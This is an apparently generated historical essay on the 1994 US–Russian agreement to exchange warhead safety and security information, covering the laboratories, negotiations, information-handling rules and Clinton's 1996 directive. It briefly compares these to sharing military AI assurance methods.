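# US–Russian warhead safety and security exchanges of the 1990s and what they imply for sharing military AI assurance methods

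## Why did the United States and Russia need to talk about warhead safety after 1991?

On 16 December 1994 the United States and Russia signed the *Agreement on the Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety and Security* (1994), which took effect in June 1995 and lapsed ten years later. The specialists who worked under it usually called it WSSX, for Warhead Safety and Security Exchange. They came from laboratories that had spent the Cold War designing warheads for use against each other's countries. Apart from joint measurements of two nuclear tests in 1988, they had had very little contact with one another.

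Warhead safety means preventing a warhead from accidentally detonating or spreading radioactive material. For example, if a truck carrying a warhead crashes and catches fire, safety measures are meant to stop the fire from setting off the explosive inside the warhead or scattering plutonium. Warhead security means preventing theft, sabotage or unauthorised use. A guard who takes a bribe to leave a depot gate open has breached security, even if the warhead inside is in perfect condition.

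Designers can build some of this protection into the weapon. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes features that keep a warhead from detonating in a fire or a fall, and coded locks (permissive action links, in American usage) that stop anyone without the code from arming it. Other protection, which the 1994 agreement calls "external means", includes fences, guards, alarms, armoured railcars and storage containers. External means are much easier to discuss with another country, because explaining a built-in feature also reveals something about the weapon.

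### What the Soviet collapse left behind

*Nuclear Weapons in Russia* (Woolf 2003), written for the US Congress, estimates that the Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons when it broke up in late 1991, including over 15,000 tactical weapons such as artillery shells, torpedoes and short-range missiles. De Andreis and Calogero put the total for mid-1993 higher, at about 32,000, with more than half in storage or awaiting disassembly. The true number was secret. The long-range weapons were in four republics (Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan), but the Soviet military had apparently kept tactical ones in all fifteen.

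In December 1991 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to send their tactical weapons to Russia by July 1992. De Andreis and Calogero and *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey, 2017) both date the last shipment from Ukraine to early May 1992. Woolf, relying on official statements, writes that the withdrawal was complete only by the end of that year. The Russian military brought home about 6,000 warheads in under six months with no serious incident. Crews mechanically disabled each warhead before moving it and loaded no more than two into a rail car. Trucks carried one warhead each, with aircraft overhead and armoured personnel carriers between the trucks.

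That was a considerable feat, and it moved the problem into Russia. De Andreis and Calogero estimated that Russia would have to destroy 27,000 to 28,000 warheads to carry out the arms reductions then proposed. To finish by 2000, it would need to dismantle more than 4,000 a year. It was actually dismantling between 2,000 and 3,000; SIPRI put the rate at about 2,000 each for Russia and the United States. Russia's depots were also filling up. Many of the secure ones lay outside its new borders, and the military was temporarily putting warheads in stores meant for conventional ammunition.

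Every warhead on its way to dismantlement also had to travel by rail. De Andreis and Calogero reproduce estimates by two Russian analysts, Alexei Arbatov and Yuri Pinchukov, that moving 3,000 to 4,000 warheads a year, at 50 to a train, would take 60 to 80 convoys, each travelling for three to five days. Arbatov and Pinchukov concluded that one or two convoys would be travelling on any given day. Their own numbers give one at most, or one every other day at the low end, but the shipments were still a concern because accidents on Russian railways were becoming more frequent.

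The fear of theft is harder to assess. In March 1992, reports circulated that a few warheads from Kazakhstan had gone to Iran. Russian and Kazakh officials denied it, and Woolf records that the US government had no evidence of any such sale. Nobody has substantiated a case of a missing Soviet warhead. De Andreis and Calogero concluded in 1995 that the system for guarding the arsenal had worked, but with a reservation about counting. They cited a 1994 US audit that found 7,732 more Stinger anti-aircraft missiles in US stockpiles than the military's records showed. If a rich and stable country's records could be that wrong, Russian assurances that every warhead was accounted for deserved some caution.

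A group at Harvard had made a more general version of the argument in November 1991. The Soviet Union had designed its controls to withstand madness, terrorism and perhaps a small mutiny, but not the break-up of the state that ran them.

### The laboratories and their ministries

Three laboratories on each side took part in the exchange. They matched each other fairly closely.

| United States | Russia | Main work |
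|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | VNIIEF, in Sarov (formerly Arzamas-16) | Warhead design |
| Livermore | VNIITF, in Snezhinsk (formerly Chelyabinsk-70) | Warhead design |
| Sandia | VNIIA, in Moscow | Non-nuclear parts of the weapon |

The Russian initials stand for the all-Russian research institutes of experimental physics, technical physics and automation. Sarov and Snezhinsk were closed cities, left off Soviet maps. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview* that the Russians at first told the Americans that Russia had no equivalent of Sandia.

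The Department of Energy oversaw the American laboratories, and the Ministry of Atomic Energy, or Minatom, oversaw the Russian ones. President Boris Yeltsin set up Minatom in January 1992, and it employed over a million people in civilian and military nuclear work. The two defence ministries also took part in the exchange because the armed forces held the finished weapons. In Russia, a branch of the Ministry of Defence called the 12th Main Directorate had custody of them.

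The Russian laboratories had been well funded by the state until the money ran out. When US Secretary of State James Baker visited VNIITF in February 1992, its managers told him that the average salary was 15 dollars a month, according to Budjeryn and colleagues. In late spring 1993, staff at Arzamas and Chelyabinsk went two months without pay and held protest rallies. The CIA estimated that about 2,000 people in the former Soviet Union had detailed knowledge of weapon design. Robert Gallucci, then an Assistant Secretary of State, thought that no more than 100 to 200 could direct a whole weapons program from design to deployment. With so few people able to do this, even a handful of departures would have mattered. In December 1991, according to Hecker's interview, the US Secretary of Energy told the US laboratory directors that President George H. W. Bush was concerned these scientists might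 leave for Iraq, Iran or North Korea, and asked what they could do about it.

The Russians did not share all of these American worries. At the first talks on the subject, in November 1991, Sergei Zelentsov, chief engineer of the 12th Main Directorate, saw no great urgency and doubted that his country needed help. Russian weapon designers had their own reasons to talk. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) includes the recollections of Rady Ilkaev of VNIIEF. He said that after the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986, most Russian weapon specialists came to believe that rules and procedures were not enough, and that safety needed technical solutions that relied less on people doing the right thing. The Americans were ahead in such technology, and Ilkaev wanted to learn about it. He also described contact with American colleagues as a way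 out of isolation.

### Blankets, railcars and the limits of assistance

The United States first responded by sending equipment. In November 1991 Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that let the Department of Defense spend up to $400 million helping the Soviet Union move, store, guard and destroy its nuclear and chemical weapons. The Senate vote was 86 to 8. The program became known as Nunn-Lugar, and its official name later became Cooperative Threat Reduction. Among other conditions, the executive branch had to certify that a recipient would not reuse components from destroyed warheads in new ones or modernise its military beyond its legitimate defence needs.

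The legal basis for the aid in Russia was an "umbrella" agreement that Bush and Yeltsin concluded in Washington on 17 June 1992, under which the two governments then signed separate agreements for each project. Much of the early aid was equipment that protected warheads from the outside. American engineers at Sandia had already fired bullets at a Kevlar blanket in front of a Russian delegation to show that it would protect a warhead in transit. By June 1993 the United States had delivered 2,520 armoured blankets. It also promised kits to strengthen up to 115 railcars, along with containers for nuclear material and equipment for responding to accidents. The Department of Defense committed money slowly at first, with only 31 million dollars across the four recipient countries by mid-1993, but the total reached 434 million by the end of September 1994.

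The 1992 umbrella agreement, also known as the *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (for "safe, secure, dismantlement"), applied to "material, training or services" that the United States provided and Russia received. Russia exempted the aid from taxes, gave up most claims for damage, and allowed American officials to inspect how it was used. Although the program was meant to make warheads safe to move and store, the text did not cover Russian specialists explaining their methods to Americans, or how either side should protect what it learned from the other.

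The agreement covered the transport and storage of weapons only in connection with their destruction. Warheads that Russia meant to keep in service could catch fire just as easily, but the stated objectives did not cover their safety.

Secrecy law made it hard to rely on a broad reading of "training" that might have allowed technical talks. In American practice, information about the safety and storage of nuclear weapons can be classified. The Department of Defense (2020), in its handbook on nuclear matters, lists it with weapon yields and deployment locations as Formerly Restricted Data, which is still a secret category despite its name. An American engineer could therefore hand over a blanket and show how to fasten it, but commit an offence by explaining what the warhead underneath could survive without it. An archived history of the cooperation, Lab-to-Lab's *Nuclear Weapons*, likewise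 states that Nunn-Lugar opened a path for assistance but that technical exchanges on safety and security needed their own framework.

Even work on equipment far removed from the workings of a weapon could require information about the weapon. One early project was a container for pits, the metal-cased cores of nuclear material that workers remove when they take a warhead apart. The container had to survive an accident and keep its contents safe for years, so its designers needed to know something about the size of Russian pits and the heat they gave off. Jerry Freedman, who worked on the project for Sandia, remembered both as delicate subjects in the first discussions, though the two teams found a way to proceed.

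### What one side could tell the other

Anyone may have public information, such as the international standards that the pit container had to meet. The law forbids disclosing classified information without special authority, and the 1994 agreement excluded it completely. The agreement also defined a middle category, sensitive information, which was unclassified but still restricted. The sender marked it, and the receiver had to keep it from outsiders, show it to no more people than the exchange required, and get the sender's clear consent before passing it to a third party. A test report on a particular container might be an example. Each sender applied the marking under its own laws, so the two countries need not have agreed on what counted as sensitive.

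These categories determine how to handle a fact once someone has assigned it to one. Choosing the category is difficult because knowledge that makes a rival's weapon safer can also do harm. For example, an American who explains why an American warhead survives a fire reveals something about how the warhead is made, and perhaps about how to defeat its protection.

Sharing a safety feature may also improve the rival's weapon. De Andreis and Calogero point out that storing a warhead apart from its missile guards against accidents and unauthorised use but slows down a launch that the leadership has ordered. A built-in feature that gave the same protection with the warhead mounted would remove that delay. If the United States had shared such a feature, Russia could have had a weapon that was both safer and quicker to use, and it is not obvious that Americans would have been better off.

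Refusing to share also carried risks, because a Russian warhead that exploded by accident or was acquired by terrorists would have become a problem for the United States within hours.

Some of those involved thought the difficulty was overstated. Lev Ryabev, a senior Minatom official, told Hecker that persuading his government had not been a major problem, since scientists with decades of experience "knew where the boundaries lay". He did insist that both sides had to benefit, because one-sided cooperation would breed suspicion. He also said that joint work on computing and physics, which yielded nothing directly applicable to a warhead, had a good effect on the Russian scientists who looked after the country's weapons. His confidence is easy to accept for blankets and railcars, but less convincing for anything inside the warhead, where the most useful advice is likely to be the most revealing.

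Military AI now raises the same dilemma. A state with a good method for checking that an AI system behaves as intended has reason to want its rival to use the method too, since a malfunction on either side could start a conflict neither wants. But sharing it may also reveal where the state's own system fails, or help the rival field a better system.

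## How was the 1994 agreement reached, and what did it permit?

The directors of the US and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites almost three years before the 1994 agreement. In February 1992 Vladimir Belugin and Vladimir Nechai, the directors of VNIIEF and VNIITF, came to Los Alamos and Livermore. Later that month, according to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *Moment Caught on Film Becomes Historic Photo*, Hecker and John Nuckolls, the director of Livermore, visited Sarov and Snezhinsk.

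A similar approach had failed less than three years earlier. In June 1989 Alexander Pavlovskii, a physicist at VNIIEF, wrote to Max Fowler of Los Alamos to propose joint experiments on very strong magnetic fields. Fowler recalled in Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996) that he took the letter home and had no way to respond.

The 1992 visits produced a written list of proposals. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Science Collaboration*, part of an online archive of the cooperation, the proposals covered basic science, arms reduction, nonproliferation and "surety", the American laboratories' word for safety and security together. Hecker reported to Washington that the Russians "knew every bit as much about nuclear weapons as we did". He concluded that the Americans had to guard their national security secrets but need not worry about giving away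 science. His conclusion was reasonable for physics, and joint physics experiments were under way by September 1993. It applies less well to warhead safety, where, as Ilkaev himself said, the Americans were ahead and had more to give away.

Sandia, which would soon lead the work on safety, did not join the directors' visits. Roger Hagengruber, one of its vice presidents, told Hecker that the invitation had come late and looked politically risky, because many in Congress resented the laboratories for their part in President Reagan's missile defence program. He later sent a colleague to Moscow on an exploratory visit, joking that Sandia would send a senior delegation if the Russians let the man come home.

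### A request that nobody answered

In December 1992 Ilkaev brought a delegation to Sandia to settle the design of the container for pits. The Russians also went to Los Alamos to discuss a storage building for nuclear material from dismantled warheads. Outside the formal meetings, they asked to talk to American specialists about dismantlement itself.

Paul White, who handled Los Alamos's work for the Nunn-Lugar program, described the conversation in Hecker's roundtable. The Russians told him that dismantlement was going to plan, but that some problems might slow it and some cooperation might help. Ilkaev listed several areas for consultation and added that the two sides would have to manage any cooperation on such a sensitive subject carefully.

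(One of the roundtable's questions puts this meeting in December 1993. That must be a slip. White dates it to December 1992, Nokes's account agrees, and by December 1993 the Russians had already presented a draft agreement.)

White saw a chance to do work that no existing program covered. He thought the governments had to be involved, so he reported the request to Washington, but he got no reply. David Nokes of Sandia blamed an American bureaucracy "geared to preventing collaboration with the Russians", in which every step needed approval from several agencies and many officials still regarded Russia as the enemy.

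The timing also suggests a kinder explanation, because the request arrived a few weeks before President Clinton took office. Steve Andreasen, who worked on these questions at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, recalled that Clinton began by ordering a broad review that covered the Soviet arsenal, arms control and nuclear testing. Until that review had made some progress, officials may have had no policy on which to base an answer.

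### The Surety Technology Initiative

The laboratories went ahead without an answer. After touring the Russian laboratories in 1993, Hagengruber took $1 million from Sandia's weapons program to fund an office that would coordinate contacts with them and start joint projects, especially on weapon safety. He said Sandia spent at least 80 percent of the money in Russia.

Nokes, whom Hagengruber put in charge, approached the Department of Energy in April 1993. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Symposia* describes a plan for all six weapons laboratories to hold workshops on safety and security technology, avoiding anything specific to weapons. The department endorsed a first approach to the Russians, and the State Department approved joint seminars. Nokes remembered that no one in Washington was willing to say no and that a few people, including Vic Alessi at Energy and Anne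 Harrington at State, were willing to say yes.

This was the Surety Technology Initiative. It had official permission but no intergovernmental agreement, and the people who ran it always saw it as a stopgap.

In July 1993 six Americans, one of them from the Department of Energy, met about 30 Russians, most of them from VNIITF, in Ekaterinburg. Talks with VNIIEF followed in Moscow. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, Viktor Mikhailov, the Minister of Atomic Energy, led VNIIEF's delegation together with Ilkaev, so the Russian side was acting with its ministry's knowledge. The Americans signed a memorandum with VNIITF on 8 July and, according to the Center's *Ekaterinburg/Moscow and Snezhinsk*, another with VNIIEF on 14 July.

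The memoranda committed the laboratories to a series of symposia on risk analysis, transport, hazardous materials, human reliability, the translation of technical documents, and the response of engineered systems to "abnormal environments" such as fires or crashes. The group in Ekaterinburg also wanted a shared glossary, which was needed because Russian ordinarily uses one word, *bezopasnost*, for both safety and security.

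Small contracts ran alongside the meetings. Nokes counted 40 projects under way by the end of September 1993, worth $500,000 in total, or an average of $12,500 each. That was a trivial sum for an American weapons laboratory, but it was worth much more in Russia, where Yuri Barmakov, the director of VNIIA, said that even modest contracts were a great help. Nokes also recalled that the Americans had dealt with several hundred Russian specialists by that date. That number seems too high for two meetings of a few dozen people, unless he was including contacts made through Nunn-Lugar.

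### Why safety and security?

Nokes told Hecker that the American laboratories agreed on surety because it was meaningful work that avoided classification problems. The second reason is puzzling at first, because much of what the laboratories know about warheads in accidents is secret.

The solution was to discuss the methods of safety engineering without discussing the weapon. For example, a risk analyst can use the records of ordinary trucks to explain how to estimate the chance that a truck will crash and burn, how hot the fire will get, and how long it will last. Only what a particular warhead does at that temperature is secret. Human reliability is similar. Researchers can study how often tired technicians at a chemical plant skip a step on a checklist, and the findings will still be useful to people who take warheads apart.

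Ilkaev gave much the same account from the Russian side. He wanted areas that would be useful to Russia without touching sensitive research, and he thought an early visit to Sandia had succeeded because its subject was "completely unclassified". Warhead safety was probably also easier to defend to a suspicious Congress than joint research on weapon physics, because more people already saw what the United States would gain from preventing an accidental explosion of a Russian warhead.

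However, general methods did not address the particular problems that had led Ilkaev to ask for help. Participants noticed this at the first symposium, where the discussion suggested that they could gain much more from topics that were more sensitive but still unclassified. A local newspaper's report on the fourth symposium included the line "We'd love them to apply the talk to the weapons".

| Symposium | Dates | Place and host | Main subject |
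|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4–9 October 1993 | Snezhinsk, VNIITF | Risk assessment and abnormal environments |
| Second | 26 October–2 November 1993 | Albuquerque, Sandia | Accident-resistant containers and transport |
| Third | 26 January–2 February 1994 | Sarov, VNIIEF | Identifying and handling hazardous materials |
| Fourth | 21–26 March 1994 | Pleasanton, California, Livermore | Safety of high explosives |

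The sources disagree on some of the meetings' dates and order. A photo caption in Lab-to-Lab's history dates the Snezhinsk meeting from 29 September to 4 October, but the later dates in the table fit better with the symposium's five days of sessions in "early October". One caption in the same history calls the Sarov meeting the second symposium, and another calls it the third. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Albuquerque and Sarov* places the Albuquerque meeting in 1994, but the participants' joint memorandum is from November 1993. Nokes, speaking from memory, put Albuquerque before Snezhinsk. The table follows the order in the surviving programs and memoranda, and the center's *Surety Symposia Photos* gives the same order. The dates of the last meeting come from the center's *Livermore/Pleasanton*.

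More than 170 experts took part in the first symposium, including officials from Minatom and the US Departments of Energy and Defense. Nearly 60 Americans and 25 Russians attended the second. In Albuquerque they discussed weapon safety and security but kept to their own limit of avoiding sensitive subjects.

VNIIA joined the exchanges late. The Americans visited it in Moscow after the Sarov symposium, and in February 1994 Minatom and Department of Energy officials signed a protocol on working with it. The protocol named cautiously chosen fields, including medical technology, industrial explosives and nuclear materials accounting.

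### From a Russian draft to a signed text

The governments had begun to act by then. Ilkaev had already consulted officials at home when he discussed with the Americans in Albuquerque, in August 1993, what a formal agreement should contain. Nokes recalled a formal meeting that month, presumably the same one, for which the US government had issued talking points. Washington then authorised preliminary talks for October, straight after the Snezhinsk symposium, and the Russians presented a draft agreement at those talks.

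Lev Ryabev, a senior official at Minatom, the ministry that ran the Russian laboratories, said that Minatom had written the details of the agreement under the Foreign Ministry's general direction and then sent the draft to the government.

Formal negotiations began in February 1994. After two more short rounds, in the spring and early summer, the negotiators initialled a final document. Mikhailov and the US Secretary of Energy, Hazel O'Leary, signed it in Moscow on 16 December 1994, and it entered into force on 1 June 1995. The Americans negotiated the agreement before President Clinton issued his general directive on nuclear cooperation with Russia in March 1996.

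White thought the negotiations went quickly because the scientists already trusted one another. Rodion Voznyuk of VNIITF believed the agreement came about because the symposia had shown Russian security officials that scientists could talk without breaking security rules. Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF said the early contacts had reassured the Russians, up to a point, that sensitive information would not leak and that neither side had a critical advantage in its designs.

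These explanations are plausible, but they come from people who built the program, recalling it about twenty years later. Nobody from the Russian security services contributed to Hecker's roundtable, so the account of what changed their minds is second-hand. Participants also differ on how easily Russia agreed. Ryabev said that persuading his government had been no great problem, whereas Vladimir Rogachev of VNIIEF remembered that some agencies balked and many details were in dispute. The two men may have been describing different levels of government.

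The negotiators also saved time by leaving much for later. The agreement contains no procedures for transmitting documents and no list of approved projects, but it set up committees to work these out.

The laboratories began arranging projects before the agreement entered into force. VNIIA drew up more than 50 proposals in late 1994 (Barmakov remembered 54, and his colleague Andrey Sviridov remembered 56) and signed its first eight contracts at Sandia in February 1995. Barmakov linked the proposals to the new agreement, while Sviridov regarded them as part of the lab-to-lab programs. Both said the distinction mattered little to VNIIA at the time.

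### What the specialists could discuss

The agreement that the US and Russian governments signed has eight articles and an annex on intellectual property. Its purpose, stated in Article 1, was to make warheads and the materials in them safer and more secure "in both States". American engineers could now ask Russian engineers for advice, whereas under the 1992 umbrella agreement assistance had gone only from the United States to Russia.

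Article 3 opened three subject areas:

- technology to make warheads and their materials safer and more secure while workers are dismantling the warheads;
- technology to protect warheads and their components through external means;
- technical assessment of published material about warhead design, and recommended criteria for deciding what may be published.

The 1992 agreement had covered weapons only if they were on their way to destruction. Article 3 of the 1994 agreement sets no such condition on external means, so specialists could discuss the containers, railcars and alarms that protected warheads still in service. For those warheads, however, the list leaves out features built into the weapon, such as coded locks. The wording on dismantlement is looser and isn't limited to external means. Specialists could come closest to discussing the inside of a warhead in that area, and they more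 or less had to, because taking a warhead apart involves working on the inside.

The safety agreement also covered publication, probably because the two countries' designers had worked on the same physics, so either country could reveal the other's secrets along with its own. If Russia published a result that the United States still classified, American secrecy on that point would lose most of its value, and a third country trying to build a bomb could read the result. The governments reaffirmed their commitment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the preamble, and Barmakov was pleasantly surprised that the Americans shared his concern about the spread of information on nuclear weapons.

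Fowler's experience with Pavlovskii illustrates what specialists can learn from each other's papers. A 1960 Los Alamos paper described using explosives to create intense magnetic fields, and Fowler guessed that it had stimulated a large Soviet effort. In the early 1980s the US Air Force was so impressed by the reported performance of one of Pavlovskii's generators that it asked Los Alamos to duplicate it. Fowler recalled that the copy performed better than the published account in one respect and worse in another. These generators were research equipment rather than warheads, but the people who assessed publications under the 1994 agreement also had to consider what a specialist could learn from a paper.

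The third area, publication, also differed from the others because the two governments shared an interest in keeping information from everyone else. When specialists discussed containers or dismantlement, each government had to worry about what the other might learn.

Within the three areas, specialists could exchange information, hold meetings, and carry out joint studies and experiments. The two ministries in charge, Energy and Minatom, could agree on other forms of cooperation, and the governments could agree to change the subject areas.

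### Who had to approve

Under Article 5, a Steering Committee with members from the US Departments of Energy and Defense, Minatom and the Russian Ministry of Defence supervised all work under the agreement. A Coordinating Group below it drafted the program of exchanges and could set up working groups. Both bodies decided by consensus, which in practice gave each of the four departments and ministries a veto. The laboratories were "principal participants" in the agreement but had no seats of their own on the Steering Committee.

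Suppose Sandia and VNIIA wanted to burn an empty warhead container together and compare measurements. The specialists would develop the idea, and the Coordinating Group would add it to the program it was drafting. The Steering Committee would then have to approve the program by consensus. Because this was a joint experiment, Article 7 also required a separate document with detailed guidelines, which the Department of Energy and Minatom both had to ratify before the experiment could begin.

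That was much slower than a memorandum between laboratories, but the engineers now knew who had authorized them to discuss the subject. In the earlier contacts, this had been unclear, and they had relied on officials who were unwilling to forbid the talks but had not approved them.

### How they had to handle what they learned

Article 6 allowed only unclassified information to be exchanged. The agreement added rules for protecting sensitive information, the category between public and classified, so that it could be shared. The symposia had avoided sensitive subjects because they had no such rules. Under the agreement, specialists could discuss unclassified matters that bore directly on weapons.

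The sender marked the material, and the receiver protected it under its own law. If Sandia sent VNIIA a marked report on the weak points of a railcar door, Russian rules would govern how VNIIA stored it, but VNIIA would need Sandia's consent to pass it on. The governments also allowed for "other programs associated with" the exchange, which somewhat loosened the limit on how many people could read the material.

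The receiver could use information only for the purposes of the agreement. A Russian engineer could therefore use an American test result to build a better storage container, but not to help design a new missile. This rule was hard to enforce because the same laboratories designed the weapons, and designers would still remember what they had learned when they returned to other work. The umbrella agreement had let American officials inspect how Russia used the aid, but the 1994 agreement contained no right of inspection, and the two sides were to settle disputes about it through consultation. A government that suspected misuse could complain, block further exchanges in the Steering Committee or withdraw, but it could not get back the information it had already shared.

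The decisions officials made before sending any information therefore mattered most. Article 6 gave each government's representatives on the Steering Committee control over what information their government sent and the procedures for sending it. How they made those decisions would depend on guidelines that the committee had not yet written.

### Money, damage and duration

Wrong or misapplied advice about explosives can kill people. In Article 7 each side gave up the right to sue the other's organisations or staff over damage caused by using information received under the agreement. If Livermore described a way of handling old explosive and a Russian technician was injured while trying it, the Russian government could not sue Livermore. Without this protection, a careful lawyer at either laboratory might have advised against sharing anything.

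The waiver applied only to damage from using information and did not mention accidents during joint experiments or contract work. Liability later became a point of dispute between the two countries.

The agreement required each side to pay its own costs unless both agreed otherwise in writing. This suited an exchange between equals, but Russia in the mid-1990s could not afford it. Vorontsova recalled that VNIIEF had paid for some of its own projects, but that Russia could not make the financial contribution envisaged at the start. She said the inequality hung over the relationship like the sword of Damocles. American money kept the work going, but it also restored some of the imbalance between donor and recipient that the agreement was supposed to end.

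In the annex on intellectual property, the two sides assumed that the work would produce little valuable intellectual property apart from copyrights. Each country could translate, reproduce and distribute papers that came out of joint work without paying royalties. Published copies had to name the authors unless they asked to remain anonymous. If the two sides could not agree on who would own an invention, they had to leave it out of the project's contract.

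Article 8 set a five-year term for the agreement. The governments could extend it for further five-year periods, but only in writing and after a joint review, so it would lapse if they did nothing. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice.

In Article 8, the governments agreed to keep protecting sensitive information they had already received if the agreement was "terminated". This was essential, because otherwise both sides would have hesitated to share information in the agreement's final year. In the annex the governments provided for "termination or expiration", but in Article 8 they mentioned only termination, and the agreement eventually expired. The natural reading is that the duty to protect the information survived anyway, since it would make little sense for expiration to end a duty that termination did not. However, a government could cite the omission to argue otherwise.

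### The three working groups

The two sides set up a working group for each broad subject. Each group had one American and one Russian chair, who came from laboratories that were natural counterparts.

| Working group's subject | Leading laboratories |
|---|---|
| Safety and security during dismantlement | VNIIEF and Los Alamos |
| Protection through external means | VNIIA and Sandia |
| Sensitive information and emergency response | VNIITF and Livermore |

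A laboratory could take part in any group, and Los Alamos joined in the work of all of them. (The 1996 Moscow Protocol on wider scientific cooperation also had three working groups, which are easy to confuse with these. A chart from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) places the entire warhead exchange inside the protocol's second group.)

German Smirnov, the chief designer of VNIIA, and John W. Kane of Sandia chaired the group on external means. Smirnov said that progress was easier on storage and transport because they were the least sensitive issues. He credited the group with delivering railcars, protective equipment and tools for emergency teams. Nunn-Lugar was already supplying much of what he listed, so it is difficult to tell how much of it the new agreement made possible.

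The group under VNIITF and Livermore had an odder combination of tasks: work on published information, which Article 3 includes, and emergency response, which it does not mention. Jeff Richardson of Livermore explained that his laboratory took part mainly because of its skills in emergency response and radiation detection, so the group's work seems to have reflected its members' skills as well as the text of the agreement.

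VNIIEF and Los Alamos handled dismantlement safety, the subject Ilkaev had raised in December 1992. White recalled that they organised only one workshop on it, and thought the sensitivity of the topic might be why. The workshop took place in Sarov in June 2000, seven and a half years after Ilkaev had asked for it.

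## How did each government decide what must not be shared?

The 1994 agreement let each government control what its own specialists sent, but it included no test for deciding what to hold back. The United States set out its tests in writing on 21 March 1996, when President Clinton signed *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-47* (PDD-47). The directive was secret at the time, but the Clinton Presidential Library has since released it and the memos submitting it to the president, following a request for a declassification review. Russia had nothing similar, and its officials relied more heavily on the judgement of senior weapon scientists.

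Clinton's directive covers all scientific cooperation with Russia on the safety and security of nuclear stockpiles and on monitoring a nuclear test ban. Its scope is wider than that of the 1994 agreement, which it does not name, though the agreement was already fifteen months old.

### How a test ban led to a directive

In August 1995 Clinton decided to seek a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small. Under such a "zero-yield" ban, both countries' laboratories would have to maintain ageing warheads they could no longer test. Clinton told Yeltsin of his decision in a letter of 11 August and said the United States wanted more contact between laboratories.

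On 15 October American diplomats gave Russia an informal paper proposing five areas of unclassified work:

- physics that matters for maintaining a stockpile;
- the use of facilities for physics experiments;
- technology and methods for keeping warheads, and the operations of nuclear forces, safe and secure;
- techniques for monitoring a test ban;
- materials science.

At their summit in Hyde Park, New York, that month, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that technical experts should discuss cooperation under a test ban. The experts met at the American embassy in London on 13 and 14 December. Victor Reis, who ran defence programs at the Department of Energy, led the Americans, and Lev Ryabev of Minatom led the Russians. Jerry Freedman, by then on assignment at the Department of Defense, recalled in Hecker's roundtable that he had asked Ryabev what worried him most about maintaining Russian warheads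 without tests. Ryabev answered "People", explaining that small changes would creep into the weapons over the years and that specialists who had never designed or tested a weapon would not be able to recognise the danger.

According to *Historical Overview of Lab-to-Lab Interactions* (2023), in December the two sides recommended work in three areas: computations, experiments and materials; warhead safety and security; and test-ban monitoring. The list shrank from five areas to three mostly because the physics topics were merged, but the operations of nuclear forces also dropped out. A likely reason is that explaining how a military handles weapons in service comes close to explaining how it would use them.

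Clinton's directive approved the same three headings. The Americans had therefore settled the list with the Russians before the president signed it. (Steve Andreasen, who sent the draft up on 12 February 1996, later said that understandings at a Moscow summit in April 1996 had also led to the directive. He must have misremembered the order, since Clinton had signed it in March.)

A further meeting in May picked specific topics. On 24 June 1996 Reis and Ryabev concluded the Moscow Protocol on wider scientific cooperation, which Freedman and Rady Ilkaev had prepared together. It had three rules of its own: discuss only unclassified topics, avoid direct applications to warheads, and choose exchanges that benefit both countries.

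### What the directive permitted

Clinton gave four reasons for cooperating. Cooperation could make the Russian stockpile more transparent and help Russia maintain and shrink it safely, with some benefit to the American stockpile. It could keep scientists in both countries competent to vouch for their warheads, a concern Ryabev had raised in London. It could help achieve other American aims, such as Russian agreement to the zero-yield ban. The United States could also learn more about Russia's nuclear weapons program.

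A project that served one of these purposes still had to pass three harm tests. The Secretary of Energy, joined where appropriate by the Secretaries of Defense and State, had to determine that it would not:

- jeopardise the security of American nuclear systems and weapons;
- enhance the military performance of Russia's nuclear weapons;
- increase the risk of nuclear proliferation.

The tests rule out different disclosures. Telling a Russian engineer how to defeat the alarm on an American storage vault would fail the first test, even if he had no bad intentions. Sharing a built-in safety feature might fail the second if it let Russia keep its warheads mounted on missiles, ready to launch. Publishing an old method of shaping explosive could pass both, because Russian designers had known it for decades, but still fail the third if a country without nuclear weapons could learn from the paper.

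Failing any one test is enough to rule out an exchange. The directive has no rule for weighing a large gain in safety against a small gain in Russian military performance, and no threshold below which officials could ignore a harm. Read literally, the second test would exclude a great deal. Keeping Russian weapon scientists competent was one of the four purposes, and competent scientists presumably help to keep Russian weapons effective. Officials must have allowed some indirect benefit to Russian weapons, or hardly anything could have gone ahead.

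Clinton also banned specialists outright from discussing classified information and from doing work with "direct applications" to designing nuclear weapons or improving their military performance. So American and Russian specialists could jointly measure how a metal behaves under a shock wave, but they could not work together to improve a warhead with the result. Only a new decision by the president could relax either ban.

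| Approved area | Some of the directive's examples |
|---|---|
| Computations, experiments and materials | Algorithms and standard test problems for highly parallel computers; basic properties of high explosives; laser experiments; ageing of materials |
| Warhead safety and security | Ageing of high explosives; combined safety and security databases, with computer models of incidents and how to respond to them; records of past accidents and near-accidents |
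| Test-ban monitoring | Seismic, underwater-sound and airborne-radioactivity sensors; on-site inspection; ways to detect a test that someone has muffled or disguised |

The approved list named topics, so officials still had to decide which individual facts to share. Records of past accidents were on the list, for example. A report that a truck carrying a warhead skidded off an icy road would be useful and fairly harmless, but if it also explained which safety device failed, and why, it would describe a weakness in an American weapon. Someone would have to read each report and perhaps cut parts of it.

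The section listing the approved areas is marked unclassified, but the paragraphs with the four purposes and the three harm tests are not. The Russians could therefore know what the Americans were willing to discuss without knowing their grounds for refusing a proposal. This protected American reasoning, but it must have made some refusals hard to predict.

### Who decided, and what happened to new ideas

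The Department of Energy ran the program, consulting the Department of Defense when necessary. It had to write internal guidelines and review each project against the directive. It also had to set up one office to handle every Russian proposal and every American reply. In December 1992, before the new rules assigned this responsibility, Paul White had passed a Russian request to Washington and heard nothing back.

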